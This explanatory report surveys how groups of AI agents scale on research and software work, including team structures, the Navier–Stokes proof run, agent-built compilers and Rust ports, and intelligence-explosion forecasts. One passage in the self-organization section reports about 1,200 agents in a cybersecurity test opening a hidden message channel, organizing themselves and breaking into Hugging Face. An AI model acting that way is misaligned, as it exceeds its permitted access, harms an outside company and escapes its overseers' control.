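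The three results don't separate the effects of exploring and checking, and extra computation could also explain part of the improvement. The team of four and the phased organization differ by only five problems, so the exact size of the difference is uncertain. But the gap between 8 and 18 problems is large enough to suggest that organization matters even for a strong model.

This is consistent with Wang and colleagues' managed teams, because their manager controlled who could communicate, while the phased organization controls when agents explore and when they check. The best structure also depends on the task. Lattimer and colleagues also used a benchmark called ProgramLab to compare ten agents in one group with the same ten in separate teams. Neither structure was better on every task, and choosing the better one raised the score by up to 13 points.

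### More agents or more time

The same amount of computing can run many agents briefly or a few for longer. Wang and colleagues found that single agents' average score on Graph Node Classification rose only from 52.0 after six hours to 52.7 after twelve. A team of two working for six hours uses as much computing as one agent working for twelve, and it scored 57.4. The better of two independent agents scored 57.6 in six hours, so the team's advantage came from the second attempt, not from sharing.

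AIRA2 compared eight agents working for three hours with one agent working for 24 hours, so both setups used 24 hours of GPU time. The eight agents did better than 59.9 percent of human competitors and the single agent did better than 56.8 percent, a difference small enough to be chance. Within this range, workers and hours were roughly interchangeable, which Brooks denied for software projects. Searching for a good solution is much easier to divide among workers than building one large program, because each agent can try a complete solution by itself.

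Adding agents without reducing the time brought smaller gains. After 24 hours, the figure was 56.8 percent for one agent, 71.2 for four and 71.8 for eight. Hambardzumyan and colleagues fitted a formula to results like these, in which N is the number of agents and t is the number of hours:

g = 0.973 × log(2.631t + 1) × log(4.854N + 1)

score = 100 × g / (g + 1)

The logarithms are to base 10. The formula gives the following scores for two budgets of GPU time:

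| Agents | Score with 24 GPU-hours | Score with 576 GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57 | 70 |
| 4 | 61 | 77 |
| 8 | 60 | 78 |
| 18 | 55 | 79 |
| 100 | 36 | 76 |

For a budget of C GPU-hours, the best number of agents is about 0.74 × √C, or about four agents for 24 GPU-hours and 18 for 576. With a budget a hundred times as large, ten times as many agents should therefore each work ten times as long. Scores vary little near the best number, so a user has little reason to find it exactly.

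The square root follows from the shape of the formula, which treats agents and time in the same way. The researchers fitted it to runs with at most eight agents over 72 hours, so the figures for 18 and 100 agents are extrapolations. In the formula, adding an agent always helps if time is held fixed, so it can't show a decline like the one in Wang and colleagues' largest teams. The fitted number in front of the square root also depends on the model. It is 0.74 for Gemini 3.0 but about 0.31 for Gemini 3.1, which gives fewer than eight agents for 576 GPU-hours.

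### Why long searches stall

Tan, Zhou and colleagues studied why agents stop improving in *Scaling Discovery Requires Forgetting* (2026). They gave the same budget to a single agent, to four parallel agents and to a team of four that could see one another's solutions. Three times during each run, the system made the team "forget" by deleting every member's conversation and all earlier solutions except the team's best. The agents then continued from that solution. The table shows average results from three runs.

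| Task | One agent | Four parallel agents | Team with forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming contest, thousands of points | 795 | 964 | 1,103 |
| Grid puzzle, score out of 100 | 64.0 | 70.2 | 80.8 |
| Kernel, processor cycles (lower is better) | 1,426 | 1,220 | 1,097 |
| Training a language model, error (lower is better) | 0.980 | 0.980 | 0.961 |

Without forgetting, all three arrangements slowed down. The four parallel agents improved their contest score by only 1.2 percent in the second half of the budget. As a session grew longer, agents reasoned less and made smaller changes. In the contest, the team's typical edit shrank from about 150 lines to 30 before the first forget. On the kernel task, single agents spent about two-thirds of their budget on turns that produced nothing, nearly always because they had decided no further improvement was possible. One agent declared 1,710 cycles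 the practical limit, but it later reached 1,644, and the best team reached 1,077.

In the human teams Brooks described, newcomers slowed the work because they didn't know the project's history, but here that lack of knowledge was part of why fresh agents did better. The best solution already contained most of what the earlier agents had learned, so fresh agents could start from it without any training.

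Tan and colleagues also took stalled runs on the contest problem and either continued them or made the agents forget. Continuing improved the score by less than 2 percent in every arrangement. Forgetting improved it by 4.5 percent for one agent, 7.0 percent for four parallel agents and 9.2 percent for the team, at little more than half the cost.

Tan and colleagues conclude that forgetting works best in a team. Their evidence is weak, because gains varied widely between runs and the team began from a lower score. On average, the parallel agents ended with about 1.05 million points and the team with about 1.04 million. Forgetting clearly helped in this test, but communication may have added little to the benefit.

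### Dependence on a verifier

Most of these experiments used tasks with an automatic score. Best-of-N needs a verifier to choose the winner, and a forum is more useful when agents can attach reliable scores to what they post. Park and colleagues found that independent agents may do better than communicating ones when there is no clear measure of progress. Without such a measure, agents can't easily tell whether a teammate's idea is worth copying.

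An inaccurate verifier reduces the value of extra attempts. In the normal model, if the verifier's scores have correlation r with true quality, choosing the highest-scoring of N attempts adds r × σ × a(N) instead of σ × a(N). With r at 0.5, the highest-scoring of 100 independent agents on Graph Node Classification would beat the average agent by about 15 points instead of 30. Teams depend less on the final choice, so they would lose less from it. But inaccurate scores would also mislead their members during the search, so the teams' mean would probably fall too.

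AIRA2 shows how much reliable scoring can matter. Normally a separate program scores each solution on data whose answers the agents can't see. When Hambardzumyan and colleagues let eight agents score their own work instead, the agents did better than 56.8 percent of human competitors after 24 hours, the same as one agent scored by the separate program. After 72 hours, the eight agents had fallen to 56.3 percent, while the single agent had risen to 63.5 percent. Lucky results and faulty scoring code had made some poor solutions look good, and the eight agents kept building on them.

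Much of the work on a large software project has no such score. A computer can measure how fast a program runs, but it can't easily measure conceptual integrity or whether customers will want the product. If ten teams each proposed a design for an operating system, someone would have to read and compare all ten.

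## What happened when many AI agents worked on one large project?

Groups of dozens to thousands of agents have completed large projects in mathematics and software, most within two weeks. The controlled experiments used at most 100 agents, so these projects are the best evidence that a much larger group can complete a large project. Nobody repeated a project with a smaller group, so the number of agents each one needed is unknown. The people who ran the projects wrote most of the accounts, and nearly all of them work for companies that sell the models or tools they used.

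### The Navier–Stokes run

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids such as water and air move. For about 90 years, mathematicians didn't know whether a flow that starts smooth always stays smooth or can develop a singularity, where its speed grows without limit in a finite time. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute made this question one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth $1 million. In September 2026 a group of AI agents proved that a singularity can form when a smooth outside force drives the fluid.

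According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), the company heard rumours on September 1 that someone had solved two of the prize problems. It had a new internal model that was unusually good at mathematics, so it set agents to work on every open prize problem and a few others. The agents could run code and read a stored copy of the internet. OpenAI divided them into groups of various sizes, and agents could communicate within their own group.

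The official Navier–Stokes problem has four versions, A to D. Proving A or B would show that the flow stays smooth, and proving C or D would show that it can break down. OpenAI gave A and B to some groups and C and D to others, and encouraged the groups to try different approaches.

Other agents worked on easier problems. One was whether a singularity can form in the Euler equations, which describe fluids without viscosity, or internal friction. Nearly 100 agents worked together for about 50 hours and proved that it can, even with no outside force. OpenAI's researchers hadn't expected this, and they decided that Navier–Stokes was now the most promising target. They moved agents to it from the other prize problems and gave them the Euler proof. Later they had Codex collect the most useful ideas from each group, and used them to guide the groups' further work. When a better-trained version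 of the model became available, they switched the agents to it.

One of the groups that received these ideas, which ran about 10,000 agents at once, found the proof on September 5, about 88 hours after the first agents started. Another model, GPT-6 Astra, then spent 17 hours writing the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The work on Navier–Stokes took 2.7 million messages and about 130 billion output tokens. According to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026), OpenAI executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars". Willison (2026) priced the tokens for all the problems at GPT-6 Astra's public rate. At that rate, the Navier–Stokes tokens would cost $6.5 million, or about $650 per agent.

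Moving agents over from other problems was much like adding people to a project already under way. In Brooks's example, a veteran spent a month training the newcomers, but these agents got the Euler proof in a prompt, so the others didn't have to stop work to teach them. OpenAI didn't measure how much the added agents sped up the work.

Some steps in the run still had to happen in order. The agents that built on the Euler proof had to wait for it, which took 50 hours. If the Euler group started with the others, about 38 hours were left for the remaining work before the final check. That check also had to wait for a complete proof. Even if finding the proof had taken no time, the 17 hours of checking would have remained, so adding agents to the search could have made the 105-hour project at most about six times as fast.

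The check would probably have taken much longer without Lean. In *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026) had groups of ordinary coding agents do research in several scientific fields. Within weeks, the agents produced more notes, drafts and proofs than the two researchers could review. The researchers estimate that a full review would take them months.

### About three messages an hour

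If all 2.7 million messages came from the group that found the proof, each of its 10,000 agents sent 270 on average, or about three an hour. Ten thousand agents form almost 50 million pairs, so if each message went to a single agent, at least 94 percent of the pairs never communicated directly.

The agents also seem to have spent little of their effort on writing messages. They produced about 48,000 tokens for every message they sent, so if a typical message was 500 tokens long, messages made up about 1 percent of their output. At that length, 270 messages would total 135,000 tokens and fit easily into a context window of a million, but all 2.7 million would total 1.35 billion tokens and fill more than 1,300 such windows. The agents therefore can't have kept one another fully informed, which is what Brooks tried to do for the OS/360 team with the project workbook.

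A very large group can evidently succeed even if most of its members never communicate. Coordination took far less work in this run than it would have if every pair of agents had exchanged messages.

The averages don't show how evenly the agents communicated. A few agents may have handled most of the traffic, and OpenAI didn't publish how many received each message. When thousands of agents rarely communicate, some may also try the same idea. Some of the 130 billion tokens probably went into repeated work, but the published figures don't show how many.

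### Would a thousand agents have been enough?

OpenAI didn't give the same problem to a smaller group, so nobody knows what the last 9,000 agents added. Suppose a group's speed grows as a power of its size, as in the equation growth economists use for research. With an exponent of 1, a thousand agents would have needed 37 days to do what 10,000 did in less than four. With an exponent of 0.5 they would have needed 12 days, with 0.2 only six, and with 0, meaning the last 9,000 agents added nothing, they would have finished just as soon. The result fits all of these possibilities. Even a second run with a thousand agents wouldn't show which is right, because the time it takes to find a proof depends partly on luck.

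Other agents have made major progress with far less computing. Gusev and Bernal Neira describe how a version of Claude worked on the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 claim that certain points of a function all lie on one line. Mathematicians had proved that about 42 percent of them do, and Claude raised this to more than 66 percent. It started and directed some sixty other agents. Its mathematics came to about 31 million tokens, as much as two or three of OpenAI's 10,000 agents wrote on average. The management researcher Ethan Mollick notes in *The Organizational AI Gap* (2026) that a mathematician working with Anthropic's newest model proved the hypothesis itself in November.

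Two mathematicians, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, also came close to OpenAI's result at the same time. They had spent almost a year on related problems with the help of Claude and Codex. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*, by August 22 they had a proof, checked in Lean, that solved a version of the Euler problem in which an outside force drives the fluid. They announced it about 12 hours before OpenAI announced its results.

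The two mathematicians solved a different problem, and OpenAI had a stronger model, so the difference between the mathematicians' year and OpenAI's 88 hours doesn't measure the benefit of having 10,000 agents. Both efforts relied on a method that Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had developed over several years, which combines an infinite series of well-behaved flows into one that breaks down.

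Buckmaster also asked whether OpenAI had trained its model on his sessions with Codex. OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work before publication, but that it can't rule out that anonymized data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models. In Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy*, Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI says that the company's Euler proof used completely different means from the pair's. Its Navier–Stokes proof followed a similar method. The rumour OpenAI heard was wrong in its details but still prompted the company to start looking. Willison suggests that even a rumour of an unpublished solution may now be enough to set off a search costing millions of dollars.

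### Can agents organize themselves?

In *The Dot and the Swarm*, Ethan Mollick (2026) says he was wrong to expect that people would manage agents much as they manage a company, by deciding who does what and who reports to whom. His reasoning rests on the "bitter lesson", the repeated finding that larger models with more computing overtake systems built on elaborate human rules. People used to write long prompts that led a model through a task step by step, until newer models planned the steps better themselves. Mollick argues that models are now learning to organize groups in the same way. When he asked Codex to brainstorm ideas for a post, it started three agents without instructions about how to divide the work. It started thirteen after he sketched three teams in a few sentences.

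He considers the Navier–Stokes run a much larger example. He calls OpenAI's own coordination "remarkably thin". The company divided the agents into groups, redirected them once and used Codex to share what each group had learned, and the agents worked out everything else.

Mollick is right about the daily work, since no human manager could have read 2.7 million messages or given 10,000 agents their next tasks. But the few decisions people made may have been the most important. OpenAI's researchers chose the problems, assigned opposite answers to different groups, recognized the value of the Euler proof, moved the agents, and chose when to pool ideas. Brooks also wanted a few people to make the main decisions and leave the rest to others.

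OpenAI also published little about what went on inside the group of 10,000. The group may have been well organized, or large enough to succeed despite a great deal of waste. To find out, someone would have to give the same computing budget to a group that organizes itself and to one with a structure designed by people.

More direct evidence comes from an incident in July 2026, when about 1,200 OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity test found a way to exchange messages and used it to break into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *A Society of Researchers* (Asaria, Gandhi and Salomone, 2026) describes how an organization formed within days. One agent took on a key role in assigning tasks, and others took on separate parts of the work. The agents also created mailboxes, recruiter roles and rules for vetoing a plan. In Wang and colleagues' much smaller teams, by contrast, a leader almost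 never emerged. The incident supports Mollick's claim that agents can organize themselves, although nobody measured how efficiently they did it.

In his later essay, Mollick describes a coordination problem that has moved from the agents to the people directing them. Executives told him that a few teams of two or three people in their companies had become ten to a hundred times more productive with AI. These teams intruded on the work of the legal, marketing, engineering and sales departments, which caused political infighting and raised questions about how to coordinate work across the company. According to Mollick, AI is still a "single-player technology", because one person can direct many agents but gets little help working with colleagues who direct their own. The productivity figures are impressions from conversations, so they can't establish how large the effect is, but the coordination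 problem resembles the one Brooks described.

### Research City

Asaria and colleagues, of the Canadian company Transformer Lab, disagree with Mollick about design. They expect any large group of agents to develop an organization, and they would rather choose it themselves than leave it to the agents. Their system, Research City, copies the institutions of science. About 10,000 agents have done research in it over its lifetime. A few hundred are principal investigators, who belong to labs, keep a record of their work and differ in how much risk they take.

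One person, the "mayor", controls a fixed pool of computing time and announces a topic, a budget and a deadline, but never assigns tasks. Each principal investigator in the invited labs can write a proposal or explain why the work isn't worth doing. Three AI judges separately score every proposal, one on method, one on value and one on boldness, and the highest-ranked proposals receive computing time. Each winning principal investigator then directs around a hundred agents.

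This limits the work of coordination. Each proposal needs three scores however many researchers there are, so the reviewing grows with the number of proposals rather than the number of pairs of researchers. But agents can write proposals with almost no effort, so they write a lot of them. One small call for proposals attracted nearly a hundred. Asaria and colleagues are considering application fees and a limit for each lab.

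The first topic was how to train language models more efficiently. The labs focused on growing a large model out of a smaller, already trained one, which should take less computing than training the large one from scratch. One lab found a small gain but couldn't say whether to count the computing used to train the small model. Another lab rebuilt the experiment, included that computing, and reported that the grown model needed about 30 percent less in total to reach the same quality. Several labs that never exchanged messages then tested the claim, and their results didn't all agree. The mayor has opened another call to settle the question.

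Repeating the tests was useful. No automatic check can quickly settle a claim like this one, so independent attempts are the best way to find out whether it is true. If the other labs had accepted the 30 percent figure and built on it, nobody would have discovered the disagreement.

Asaria and colleagues haven't compared Research City with unorganized agents, or with a supervisor that assigns all the work, on the same computing budget, so we can't tell whether the judges and grants helped. They mention an earlier test in which 16 agents organized in a similar way produced better and more original findings than 16 independent ones. That result is encouraging, but the group was much smaller.

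### Hundreds of agents, one program

Software is a harder test of coordination than a proof search, because the agents all change the same program. Four developers have described large software projects built by agents. *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* (Lin) describes how agents at Cursor, which makes coding tools, wrote a web browser. *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (Carlini) describes how agents at Anthropic wrote a compiler. In the other two projects, agents translated an existing program into the programming language Rust. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) covers the translation of Bun, a tool for running JavaScript programs, and *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot* (Toub, 2026) covers that of the software behind GitHub's coding agent.

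| Project | What the agents had to work from | Time | Lines of code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor's browser | A goal | Nearly a week | Over 1 million |
| Anthropic's compiler | Test suites and a working compiler to compare with | Two weeks | 100,000 |
| Bun | The old program and its tests | 11 days | About 1 million |
| GitHub's Copilot runtime | The old program and automated tests | 14.5 weeks | Over 800,000 |

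Lin's first system had no hierarchy. Each agent checked a shared file to see what the others were doing, claimed a task and updated its status. A lock prevented two agents from claiming the same task, but agents held it for too long or failed to release it. Twenty agents got only as much done as two or three, because they spent most of their time waiting.

This is contention, the first source of slowdown in Gunther's scalability law. For 20 agents to produce the output of two or three, the law's contention parameter, s, has to be between about 0.30 and 0.47. At those values, even an unlimited number of agents would do the work of only two or three.

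Lin replaced the lock with a system that rejected an agent's change if the file had changed since the agent last read it. This ended the waiting, but the agents now made small, safe changes, and none of them took responsibility for the difficult tasks.

Lin solved most of these problems by dividing the roles. Planners studied the program and created tasks, workers each completed one task without communicating with the others, and a judge decided after each cycle whether to continue. Hundreds of workers could then change the same program with few conflicts. Lin also tried adding an integrator to check quality and resolve conflicts, but it became a bottleneck, and the workers could handle conflicts themselves. This took a lot of experimenting with prompts, which fits Mollick's old view of managing agents better than his new one. But he used models from around January 2026, such as GPT-5.2,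 and later ones may need less direction.

### Sixteen agents and the same bug

Nicholas Carlini had 16 Claude agents write a compiler for the C language, a program that translates C code into instructions a machine can carry out. The work took nearly 2,000 sessions and cost just under $20,000. The agents had no manager and sent no messages. Like Lin's agents, they used locks, but each task had its own lock, so no agent had to wait for a single shared file. An agent claimed a task by creating a small file named after it. If another agent had already claimed that task, the agent had to choose a different one.

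At first the work was easy to divide. Carlini had collected large test suites, so each agent could pick a different failing test. Once the compiler passed 99 percent of the tests, each agent tried to compile a different small program.

Then the agents started using the compiler on the Linux kernel, the core program of the operating system. This was one enormous test that the compiler would either pass or fail. All 16 agents hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote one another's fixes, so they achieved no more than one agent would have.

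Carlini got the agents working separately again by using GCC, an established compiler he could trust. In each test, GCC compiled most of the kernel's files, chosen at random, and the new compiler compiled the rest. If the kernel worked, the new compiler had handled its files correctly. If the kernel failed, the agent could narrow down the fault by having GCC compile some of the new compiler's files instead.

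For example, suppose the kernel has 1,000 files and the new compiler gets 20 of them wrong. If it compiles all 1,000, every agent hits the same fault first. If each agent instead tests a random 50 files, about ten of the 16 agents will have at least one fault to work on, and together they can separately find about eleven different faults. Some faults appeared only when two particular files were compiled together, so Carlini needed another method to search for these pairs.

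The finished compiler could build Linux for three kinds of processor, but the code it produced was less efficient than GCC's, even with GCC's optimizations turned off. Agents often wrote functions that already existed, so Carlini assigned one agent to merge duplicates. Near the end, new features kept breaking old ones. Chris Lattner, who has built several widely used compilers, reviewed the compiler's source code and was generally impressed. According to Willison's summary (2026), he concluded that design and stewardship matter more when AI automates coding.

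### Translating a program file by file

Jarred Sumner's agents translated an existing program, Bun, which consisted of 1,448 files in the Zig programming language. Each agent could read the old version of a file to see exactly what the new one had to do. Bun already had modules and interfaces, so the agents didn't have to negotiate them. Sumner first spent about three hours working out a translation guide with Claude, and agents made a table of how long each piece of data should stay in memory. He then tried the method on three files before starting on the rest.

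About two minutes into the full run, the agents began to interfere with one another because they were sharing one copy of the code. One agent set aside everyone's unsaved changes, another brought them back, and a third discarded whatever wasn't saved. Sumner banned the commands responsible and split the agents into four groups of 16, each with its own copy of the code.

During the first nine hours, the agents saved about 758,000 lines of code, none of which worked yet. Getting it to run and pass its tests took the next nine days, which is consistent with Brooks's view that writing code is a small part of a project.

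The agents could share most of this remaining work too. The Rust compiler produced a list of about 16,000 errors, and Sumner's system grouped them by part of the program and divided them among 64 agents. Later it handed out failing tests in the same way, and the number of test files with failures fell from 972 to 23 in two days. Bun's tests were in TypeScript, one of the languages Bun runs, so the same tests, with more than a million checks, worked for both versions. Two more agents reviewed every change. They saw the change but not the first agent's reasoning, and had instructions to assume the change was wrong.

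Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year, or roughly 750 engineer-days. Running 64 agents for 11 days comes to at most 704 agent-days. On these figures, each agent did about as much in a day as an engineer would have, and most of the time saved came from having more workers. Workers and months were nearly interchangeable for this job, as they are in Brooks's example of harvesting wheat.

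The comparison depends on Sumner's guess about the engineers. The tokens cost about $165,000, and the translation introduced 19 known bugs, all since fixed. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently, so they were easy to miss when comparing two files side by side.

GitHub's engineers replaced their program one part at a time. An interface called N-API let the new Rust parts work with the old ones, so the engineers could keep releasing the product. According to InfoQ's *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (2026), the work took 128 pull requests over about 14.5 weeks, and people reviewed the changes. The pull requests averaged more than 6,000 lines each, at a rate of about nine a week. The project took about nine times as long as Bun's, though the two new programs are of similar size. Human review and the need to keep the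 old and new parts working together may account for some of the difference.

Toub writes that a rewrite of this size "wasn't affordable before agents". Jovanović notes in *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration* (2026) that headlines credited one engineer and $120,000 in tokens. Those headlines leave out the reviewers and everyone who wrote the original program. The original programmers had decided what the software should do and how its parts should fit together before any agent started. On the late projects Brooks had in mind, people are often still making those decisions when the manager asks for more staff.

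## How do forecasts of AI progress treat the limit on parallel work?

Most forecasts of automated AI research model crowding with a single exponent, λ, so that each extra researcher adds less but always adds something. On that assumption, a laboratory with enough AI agents can make progress at any speed. Trammell argues that there is also a ceiling on how many researchers can work productively at once and that it may determine how far AI progress accelerates, but nobody has measured this ceiling.

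### The feedback loop

In a software intelligence explosion, AI progress accelerates because AI systems improve AI software, while the stock of computing hardware stays fixed. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) defines software as everything except the hardware, including algorithms, training data and the tools built around a model. Once AI can do all of a lab's research, better software lets the lab run more or better AI researchers on the same chips, and those researchers then improve the software further.

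The initial increase in labor from automating AI research would be very large. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) estimate that OpenAI can generate about 10 trillion tokens a day. In one set of AI research tasks, models used about 500,000 tokens on work that takes a person up to a day. At that rate, OpenAI could run the equivalent of 20 million workers, though the true figure could be about ten times higher or lower. The leading companies now employ thousands of researchers.

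Forethought estimated in 2025 that AI software doubled in efficiency about every six months. Even if that pace never increased, 20 million AI workers would become 80 million after a year.

If the number of AI researchers doubles, the pace of progress may double, rise by 40 percent or not change at all, depending on how well they can divide the work. The whole loop therefore depends on how much adding researchers speeds up progress, which is much like the question Brooks asked about programmers.

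### The initial speed-up

Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) models the loop in detail. It begins when a laboratory replaces each human researcher with 30 equally able AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast. This gives 900 times as much thinking, but experiments still have to share the same computers. In the model, the speed of software progress is proportional to

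(thinking speed × copies^λ)^α × (computing power)^(1−α).

The exponent α measures how strongly progress depends on thinking rather than on computing power for experiments. Forethought sets α at 0.5 and λ at 0.6. With these values, running 30 times as many copies speeds up progress by a factor of 2.8. Making the copies think 30 times as fast multiplies that by 5.5, for a total speedup of about 15.

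The crowding exponent, λ, applies only to copies, so the speed-up in software progress depends on how much of the extra thinking comes from adding copies. The table shows this speed-up for three ways of getting 900 times as much thinking, at three values of λ.

| Extra thinking | λ = 0.2 | λ = 0.6 | λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 900 times as many copies | 2.0 | 7.7 | 30 |
| 30 times as many copies, 30 times as fast | 7.7 | 15 | 30 |
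| The same number, 900 times as fast | 30 | 30 | 30 |

Forethought also drew on survey answers from five AI researchers. Their answers implied a tenfold speed-up in software progress when they were asked about the total, and a 28-fold speed-up when they were asked about each source of improvement separately. Forethought settled on a speed-up of 2 to 32 times, with a median of 8, partly because weaker AI systems will already have made many of the easiest improvements by then. This range includes most views about crowding, but it is based on judgment, not on any test of parallel workers.

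### Whether progress keeps accelerating

After the initial jump, two effects compete. Better software provides more researchers, but further improvements become harder to find. Forethought writes β for the second effect, which is 1 − φ in the equation that growth economists use. With computing power fixed, the percentage growth rate of software is proportional to

(number of AI researchers)^(λα) / (level of software)^β.

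The number of researchers rises in step with the level of software. The growth rate therefore increases if λα is greater than β, which is the same as saying that r is greater than 1, where

r = λα / β.

The ratio r is the number of times software doubles when the total research effort so far doubles. A similar ratio for the US economy is about 0.27, far too low for such a loop to accelerate.

Forethought bases its estimate for AI on computer vision, where training efficiency doubled about 1.4 times for each doubling of researchers. It doubles this figure because more efficient training also produces more capable models, then raises it to 4 to include improvements made after the main training run. It lowers the figure to 3 because computing power for experiments would stop growing, and to 1.7 because researchers would no longer be finding new methods for ever larger machines. It then lowers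 it to 1.2 because the remaining improvements get harder.

Any one of these adjustments could move r from one side of 1 to the other. Forethought uses a range of 0.4 to 3.6 for r, which gives about a 60 percent chance that progress accelerates.

The next table shows how much r matters. It gives the pace of software progress once software is about a thousand times better, relative to the pace just after the initial speed-up. For simplicity, r is constant in each row.

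| r | Time for each doubling, compared with the last | Pace after ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 15% longer | 0.25 times |
| 1.2 | 3% shorter | 1.4 times |
| 2.4 | 11% shorter | 3.4 times |

In Forethought's full model, r falls as software approaches a limit somewhere between a million and ten million billion times the starting level, so the loop always ends eventually. Forethought estimates about a 60 percent chance of at least three years' worth of AI progress in one year, and about a 20 percent chance of at least ten years' worth. These estimates compare progress from software alone with recent progress from software and hardware together.

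### What a lower λ changes

λ seems to be the decisive term in the formula for r. Forethought's median values are λ = 0.6, α = 0.5 and β = 0.25, which give r = 1.2. If λ were 0.2, the average that Sequeira and Neves found, r would fall to 0.4 and progress would slow down after the initial jump.

However, Forethought estimates r by comparing how fast software improved in the past with how fast the number of researchers grew, rather than by calculating it from λ. As with the US growth figures, a lower λ with a lower β fits the same record, so r stays the same.

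In that case λ affects how quickly the pace changes rather than whether it rises. Chan and colleagues' figures illustrate this, although they don't discuss the point. Leaving out computing power, they average Ho and Whitfill's estimates for three areas of AI research and get λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, so r is about 1.4. If software doubles every 4.5 months at first, progress becomes ten times as fast after about 17 months.

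A λ of 1.40 means that a hundred times as many researchers would make progress about 630 times as fast. This is hard to believe for any field where people duplicate one another's work. Ho and Whitfill measured research effort by counting authors who had published in each area, which may miss contributors from neighbouring areas. With λ at 0.6 and the same r, the tenfold acceleration would take about 37 months. That is still very fast, but governments and companies would have more than twice as long to react.

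The estimates of r are also uncertain. The central values for the three areas range from 1.2 to 1.9, but two of the three 90 percent intervals extend below 1, one of them to 0.38.

### The parallelization ceiling

Trammell objects that all these calculations put no limit on the speed of progress. They imply that a laboratory with enough researchers could finish a year's research in ten minutes, even if λ were 0.2. Historical data can't support that implication, because no field has ever gained researchers on anything like the scale that automation would allow.

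He proposes that the effective amount of research is limited by whichever is scarcer, the raw research input or the "parallelization technology" needed to divide the work, carry it out, coordinate it and combine the results. The parallelization ceiling is the most research effort a field can use productively at once with the tools available at the time, so adding researchers above that ceiling does not increase the effective amount of research.

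Suppose research input rises a millionfold and λ is 0.5. Without a ceiling, progress becomes 1,000 times as fast. With a ceiling at 10,000 times the present input, it becomes only 100 times as fast, and 99 percent of the added researchers contribute nothing. Doubling the number of researchers would then have no effect, but doubling the ceiling would make progress 41 percent faster.

| Research input, compared with now | Progress without a ceiling | Progress with a ceiling at 10,000 |
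|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 times | 10 times |
| 10,000 | 100 times | 100 times |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 times | 100 times |
| 100,000,000 | 10,000 times | 100 times |

The two columns are identical until input has grown ten-thousandfold. US research input grew less than thirtyfold over 66 years in the figures Erdil and colleagues used, so a ceiling this high would not have affected them. An AI laboratory could reach that ceiling at once by going from 2,000 human researchers to 20 million AI researchers.

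Amdahl's law also limits the speedup from extra workers, but it applies to a fixed job whose serial share doesn't change. Trammell's ceiling can rise as tools improve. For example, engineers with an accurate simulator of a factory's production line could test many changes at once instead of one at a time.

The sharp cut-off is a simplification. In real groups, the benefit of another worker probably shrinks gradually well before it reaches zero, and in Gunther's formula it eventually becomes negative. Trammell's version is useful because it separates two quantities that λ combines, the amount of crowding today and the number of additional researchers the field could absorb.

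### Three ways the ceiling could rise

The limit on parallel work can rise, and in the long run how fast it rises matters more than its current level. Trammell distinguishes three cases. If parallelization technology improves at least as fast as effective research input, the limit never slows progress and the usual forecasts hold. If it improves more slowly than research input but faster than the technological frontier, an explosion still occurs, but more slowly. If it improves only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate once but not keep raising it.

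Under Forethought's median values, the laboratory can run twice as many AI researchers each time software doubles, but with r at 1.2 it needs 1.78 times as many to keep up the same percentage growth. If the ceiling already limits the laboratory, the pace depends on how the ceiling's growth per software doubling compares with these two numbers.

| Rise in the ceiling with each doubling of software | Pace after ten doublings | Trammell's case |
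|---|---|---|
| 2 times or more | 1.4 times | The usual forecast |
| 1.9 times | 1.2 times | A slower explosion |
| 1.78 times | Unchanged | Steady exponential growth |

If the ceiling rose by only 1.5 times with each doubling, progress would slow to 0.6 times its starting pace after ten doublings. The margin between acceleration and steady growth is narrow here because r is only slightly above 1. With r at 2.4, the laboratory would need only 1.33 times as many researchers with each doubling, so even a ceiling that rose quite slowly would allow some acceleration.

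Estimates of r are therefore still informative. If r is below 1, the loop doesn't accelerate, whether or not there is a ceiling. If r is above 1, forecasters also need to know how quickly the ceiling rises, and no historical series measures that. Trammell thinks parallelization technology has usually kept pace with the supply of researchers. Even if he is right, it might not keep pace with a supply that doubles every few months.

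### Ways around the ceiling

Trammell gives several reasons why the ceiling may matter less than it seems. Switching from human to AI researchers could raise it sharply and at once, because AI copies need no ramp-up and can share code and experiment records directly. A hundredfold increase in the ceiling would allow between six and seven more doublings of the workforce, which would take about two and a half years at 4.5 months each, or less if the doublings speed up. By then, AI might be so advanced that the ceiling no longer mattered much in practice.

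A laboratory can also improve each researcher instead of adding more. AI systems could think faster or get better at choosing which experiments to run, and neither requires dividing the work among more of them. Trammell adds that AI researchers presumably won't leave to start competing companies, and that in some economic models this retention speeds up technological development a great deal.

These gains may arrive together with the extra copies. Forethought cites a rough estimate by the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt that a millionfold increase in effective computing (hardware and software combined) would allow 1,000 times as many copies that think four times as fast and are much more capable. In Forethought's formula, the extra copies would make software progress 7.9 times as fast and the faster thinking would double that, for a total of about 16. If a ceiling let the laboratory use only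 ten times as many copies, the total would fall to about four. Both totals leave out the gain in capability, which may be the most valuable of the three and is the hardest to express as a number of workers.

Agents can also work on raising the limit on parallel work by building better coordination tools. Trammell gives the example of Anthropic's software for running teams of agents, which lets one project use more computing power productively. Forethought suggests that AI systems might eventually exchange their internal representations instead of writing messages, and guesses that better coordination could be worth a factor of three to ten. But raising the limit is also a research problem with serial steps, so a laboratory can't count on solving it quickly just by assigning more agents.

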